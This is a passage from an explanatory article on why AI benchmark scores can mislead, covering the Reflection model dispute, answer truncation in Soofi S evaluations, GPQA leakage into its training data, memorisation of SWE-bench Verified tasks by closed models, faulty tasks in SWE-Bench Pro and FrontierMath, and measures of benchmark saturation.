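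Chaudhary also released the weights, training data and code, and denied having used Claude. Shumer conceded that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported". Some people remained sceptical. Yuchen Jin, whose company had worked to host the model, noted that Chaudhary claimed to have reproduced all but two of the scores, but his own figures showed that at least four had changed. A Reddit user pointed out that a month was long enough to train a new model that would back up Chaudhary's story.

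Shumer could have addressed that last objection by publishing a hash of the tested weights with his announcement. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anything in the file does. Anyone could then have checked whether the October release was the same model. No equivalent check exists for a model on a private server, where the owner can swap one model for another without anyone noticing.

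Contamination may have had nothing to do with the inflated scores. Chaudhary said his tests found no significant overlap between the training data and the benchmarks. The developers had also written on Reflection's page that they checked every benchmark with LLM Decontaminator, the tool that Yang and colleagues built to find reworded test problems. Few developers report using anything as thorough, but the tool can't detect a bug in the program that calculates the scores.

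### The same settings can still be unfair

Publishing the right weights doesn't guarantee that outsiders will get the same score. In *Adding Evaluation Results*, tejeshbhalla posted scores for Glaive's re-released Reflection weights from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of open models. The model scored exactly zero on MATH's hardest level but 59.35% on a difficult multiple-choice test in the same run, so the weights weren't simply broken. Reflection puts its final answer inside special tags, and its developers had graded only the text inside them. The leaderboard's program probably couldn't read the answers.

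The developers of Soofi S had a similar problem with their own tests. Soofi S is a German-English model with about 30 billion parameters, built by a publicly funded German consortium. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) reports that it first scored 9.8% on Minerva-500, a test of competition mathematics. The developers' testing program had stopped every answer at the first blank line or after 1,024 tokens, often before the model reached a result. When they removed the blank-line rule and raised the token limit to 4,096, the same model scored 79.4%. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, rose from 5.6% to 64.0%.

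Identical settings, the usual standard for a fair comparison, can still favor one model. Both models ran under the same settings each time, but a short limit on answer length can ruin the score of a model that reasons at length while barely affecting one that writes brief solutions. Under the first settings, a weaker but terser model could easily have beaten Soofi S. A fairer test lets every model finish its answer and reports how much text each one used. Publishing the answers also helps, because readers can quickly see when solutions break off midway.

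Failures as bad as Reflection's seem to be uncommon among the leading developers. Epoch AI compared their reported scores on GPQA Diamond with its own runs, found that most agreed closely, and concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. That is reassuring about developers' honesty and competence, but it isn't evidence against contamination. If a model has memorised part of a test, an outsider who runs the test correctly will get the same inflated score as the developer.

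### A leak that only public data could expose

Soofi S is also an example of what a search of the training data can find. Its developers published QA-base, a dataset they had used in the last main phase of pretraining. It was meant to contain reworded versions of the training sets of 25 standard benchmarks, in English and German. Shortly after the release in 2026, people outside the project examined the dataset and found reworded questions from GPQA, including its Diamond subset, some in English and others in machine-translated German.

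Droste and colleagues confirmed the finding and traced it to a file label. GPQA has no training set, but its publishers posted all the questions as a single file, which Hugging Face labels "train" by default. The program that built QA-base chose files by their labels, so it took the whole test. The team accepted responsibility for not checking.

The leak had not been visible in the model's scores. Its GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% over the last main phase of training, with no jump when the contaminated data came in. Scores on clean tests also rose, by 18.3 points on the coding test HumanEval and by 9 points on the science questions in MMLU, so a gain of 11 points looked normal. For the same reason, the scores can't be used to work out how much of the gain was real. That would require training the model again without the leaked questions.

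The methods that outsiders use on models with private training data would probably have missed this leak. A completion test checks for exact wording, but the model had trained on reworded and translated copies. If the team had released only the weights, people would most likely still accept the model's GPQA score.

The team then searched the rest of QA-base for the same mistake and found three more affected benchmarks, none of which it had used in its evaluation. It removed the GPQA scores, recalculated the averages for every model in its tables, and released a corrected dataset. It disclosed all four benchmarks because it didn't retrain Soofi S, so anyone who tests the model on them will still get contaminated scores.

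To prevent a repeat, the developers now check each dataset against a list based on its original publication, which directly addresses the cause. They also screen the final training data for n-gram overlap with their tests, but this check is weaker because n-gram filters often miss reworded questions and can hardly catch German translations of English ones.

The bug shouldn't have affected GSM8K or MATH, which have separate, correctly labelled training and test sets. But developers routinely take thousands of datasets from Hugging Face, and other math tests also lack a training set.

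### Closed models had seen a test too

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test it released in 2024. The test has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a bug or a requested change and has to write the code, which the project's own tests grade. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for dropping it: models had seen some of the tasks in training, and many of the tasks were faulty.

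OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three closed models for memorised tasks: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task and could change its approach as it went. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so from a task's ID alone, and gave the line numbers of the change.

GPT-5 had the right answers when it generated the questions, so the questions might have given them away. OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for such leaks, then reviewed them by hand. The examples are convincing evidence that all three models had been trained on some of the tasks. But OpenAI doesn't say what share of the test each model could recall, so we can't work out how much contamination inflated the scores, or whether one company's model benefited more than another's.

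The benchmark also had faulty tasks. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed, and they found serious problems in 82 of them (59.4%). Many had tests that required a detail the description never mentioned, such as the name of a function. Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, so a model that had never seen the tasks would be unlikely to score much above 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

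GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't mention. The model's reasoning on that task included the detail that the project had added such a parameter at around that time. If the model solved all 31 tasks from memory, memorization raised its score by about 6 points.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but soon withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. The best models had scored 80.3%, so if only 70% of the tasks are sound, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have lax tests that accept incomplete work, but others demand details that a model could only have guessed or remembered.

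The SWE-bench audit was unusual because a developer published evidence against its own model. It also gives us reason not to assume that GPT-4 is uncontaminated just because it is the closed model in these comparisons.

### What to publish with a score

According to Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), OpenAI published the results of its two audits but not its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, other researchers can't remove the broken tasks and recalculate the scores. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that lists what reviewers checked and removed, any requirements the tests assume but don't state, and the steps taken to look for leaks. The trail would also include a separate score for any part of the test that is cleaner than the rest.

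He wants companies' private tests to meet the same standard. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, a score nobody outside the company can verify. It gave no results for other companies' models and didn't explain how it had made or checked the tasks.

An audit trail for a claim about GSM8K or MATH could include every answer from both models, the grading program, and a second score on the problems that have no match in the training data. This would have exposed several of the faults described so far, such as Reflection's unreadable answers. But publishing the answers puts more worked solutions online, where developers may collect them to train the next model. If the test is private, the answers can also reveal its questions, so testers could wait to publish them until they retire the test.

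### Private tests have problems of their own

During the Reflection affair, Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, said that manipulating public benchmarks such as GSM8K was easy enough to be student homework. For example, a developer could train on reworded test questions. He recommended private tests run by third parties, or blind comparisons in which people judge the models' answers.

Private tests make it harder to train on the questions, but outsiders have to trust whoever holds them. For example, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. This became widely known only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and later admitted that it should have been more open about the arrangement.

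OpenAI's access to FrontierMath doesn't prove that it trained on the problems. But a developer that can see a test can learn which kinds of problem to prepare for, even if it never trains on the questions. Comparing an OpenAI model with an open-weight model whose developers have never seen the problems is therefore not quite fair.

An audit in June 2026 also found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. If all of them made the stored answer wrong, a perfect model would score only 58%, though some were presumably less serious. Such mistakes are harder to find in a private test because very few people can look through it. Thousands of people have worked with GSM8K, which is public, since 2021, and they have found many of its wrong answers. The hardest problems also have the fewest reviewers able to check them.

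Using a private test also gradually exposes it. Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computers without sending the questions to its developer. Testing a closed model means sending every question to the developer's servers, which is why the GSM1k team held some problems back. A promise not to store the questions helps, but outsiders can't verify that the developer keeps it. After a few rounds of testing, the closed model's developer could have a complete copy of the questions while the open model's developer has none.

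### Do private tests stay useful longer?

A test stops being useful for comparing the best models once they all get nearly the same score, which researchers call saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured it on 60 benchmarks and found no meaningful difference between public and private ones. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, *s*₁ and *s*₅, with the gap that chance might produce:

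*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE.

*S* is near 1 when the top five models' scores are too close to separate and near 0 when they are far apart. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, defined as an *S* of at least 0.7.

The result for private benchmarks is weak because only four of the 60 were private. With so few, the standard error for the share that are saturated is up to 25 percentage points, so the study could have missed a large difference.

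The index also depends on how the researchers estimate SE, the standard error of the gap. For a test with *n* questions, they replace *n* with √*n* in the usual formula so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. If the best model scores 95% on a test the size of GSM8K and the fifth-best scores 93%, their formula gives an index of 0.88, which counts as high saturation, while the usual formula gives 0.01, which counts as very low. When Akhtar and colleagues compared the two formulas, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. The claim that nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated is therefore much less secure than the ranking.

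Private tests can still be useful against contamination even if they saturate as fast as public ones. Models can reach the top of a private test because they have become better at the task, as they did on GSM1k. Keeping a test private is meant to stop contamination from inflating scores, and the study doesn't measure whether it does. The study does suggest that a private test needs replacing about as often as a public one. Larger tests were less prone to saturation, presumably because they can distinguish between models that are close in ability.

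### Who checks open models' mathematics?

Academic projects such as MathArena and First Proof have published the most detailed results. Neither can determine whether a particular model trained on GSM8K or MATH, but both avoid the question by using newer problems.

Epoch AI and companies such as Artificial Analysis and Vals AI also run their own tests, and governments have begun to do the same. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a comparison of DeepSeek's open-weight models with leading American models on tests that included contest mathematics, coding and security.

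Several of these organizations have ties to the companies they assess. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Scale AI, which created GSM1k, sells training data to developers. Akhtar and colleagues disclose that some members of their research coalition had worked on models in the study. These ties are a good reason to want a second tester with different funders, though they don't make the results wrong.

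Most of these bodies test finished models and don't search training data. Outsiders who chose to look through a public dataset found the GPQA questions in Soofi S's data. No institution has taken on that work for open models in general, and most of the models that developers have compared with GPT-4 have no public dataset to search.
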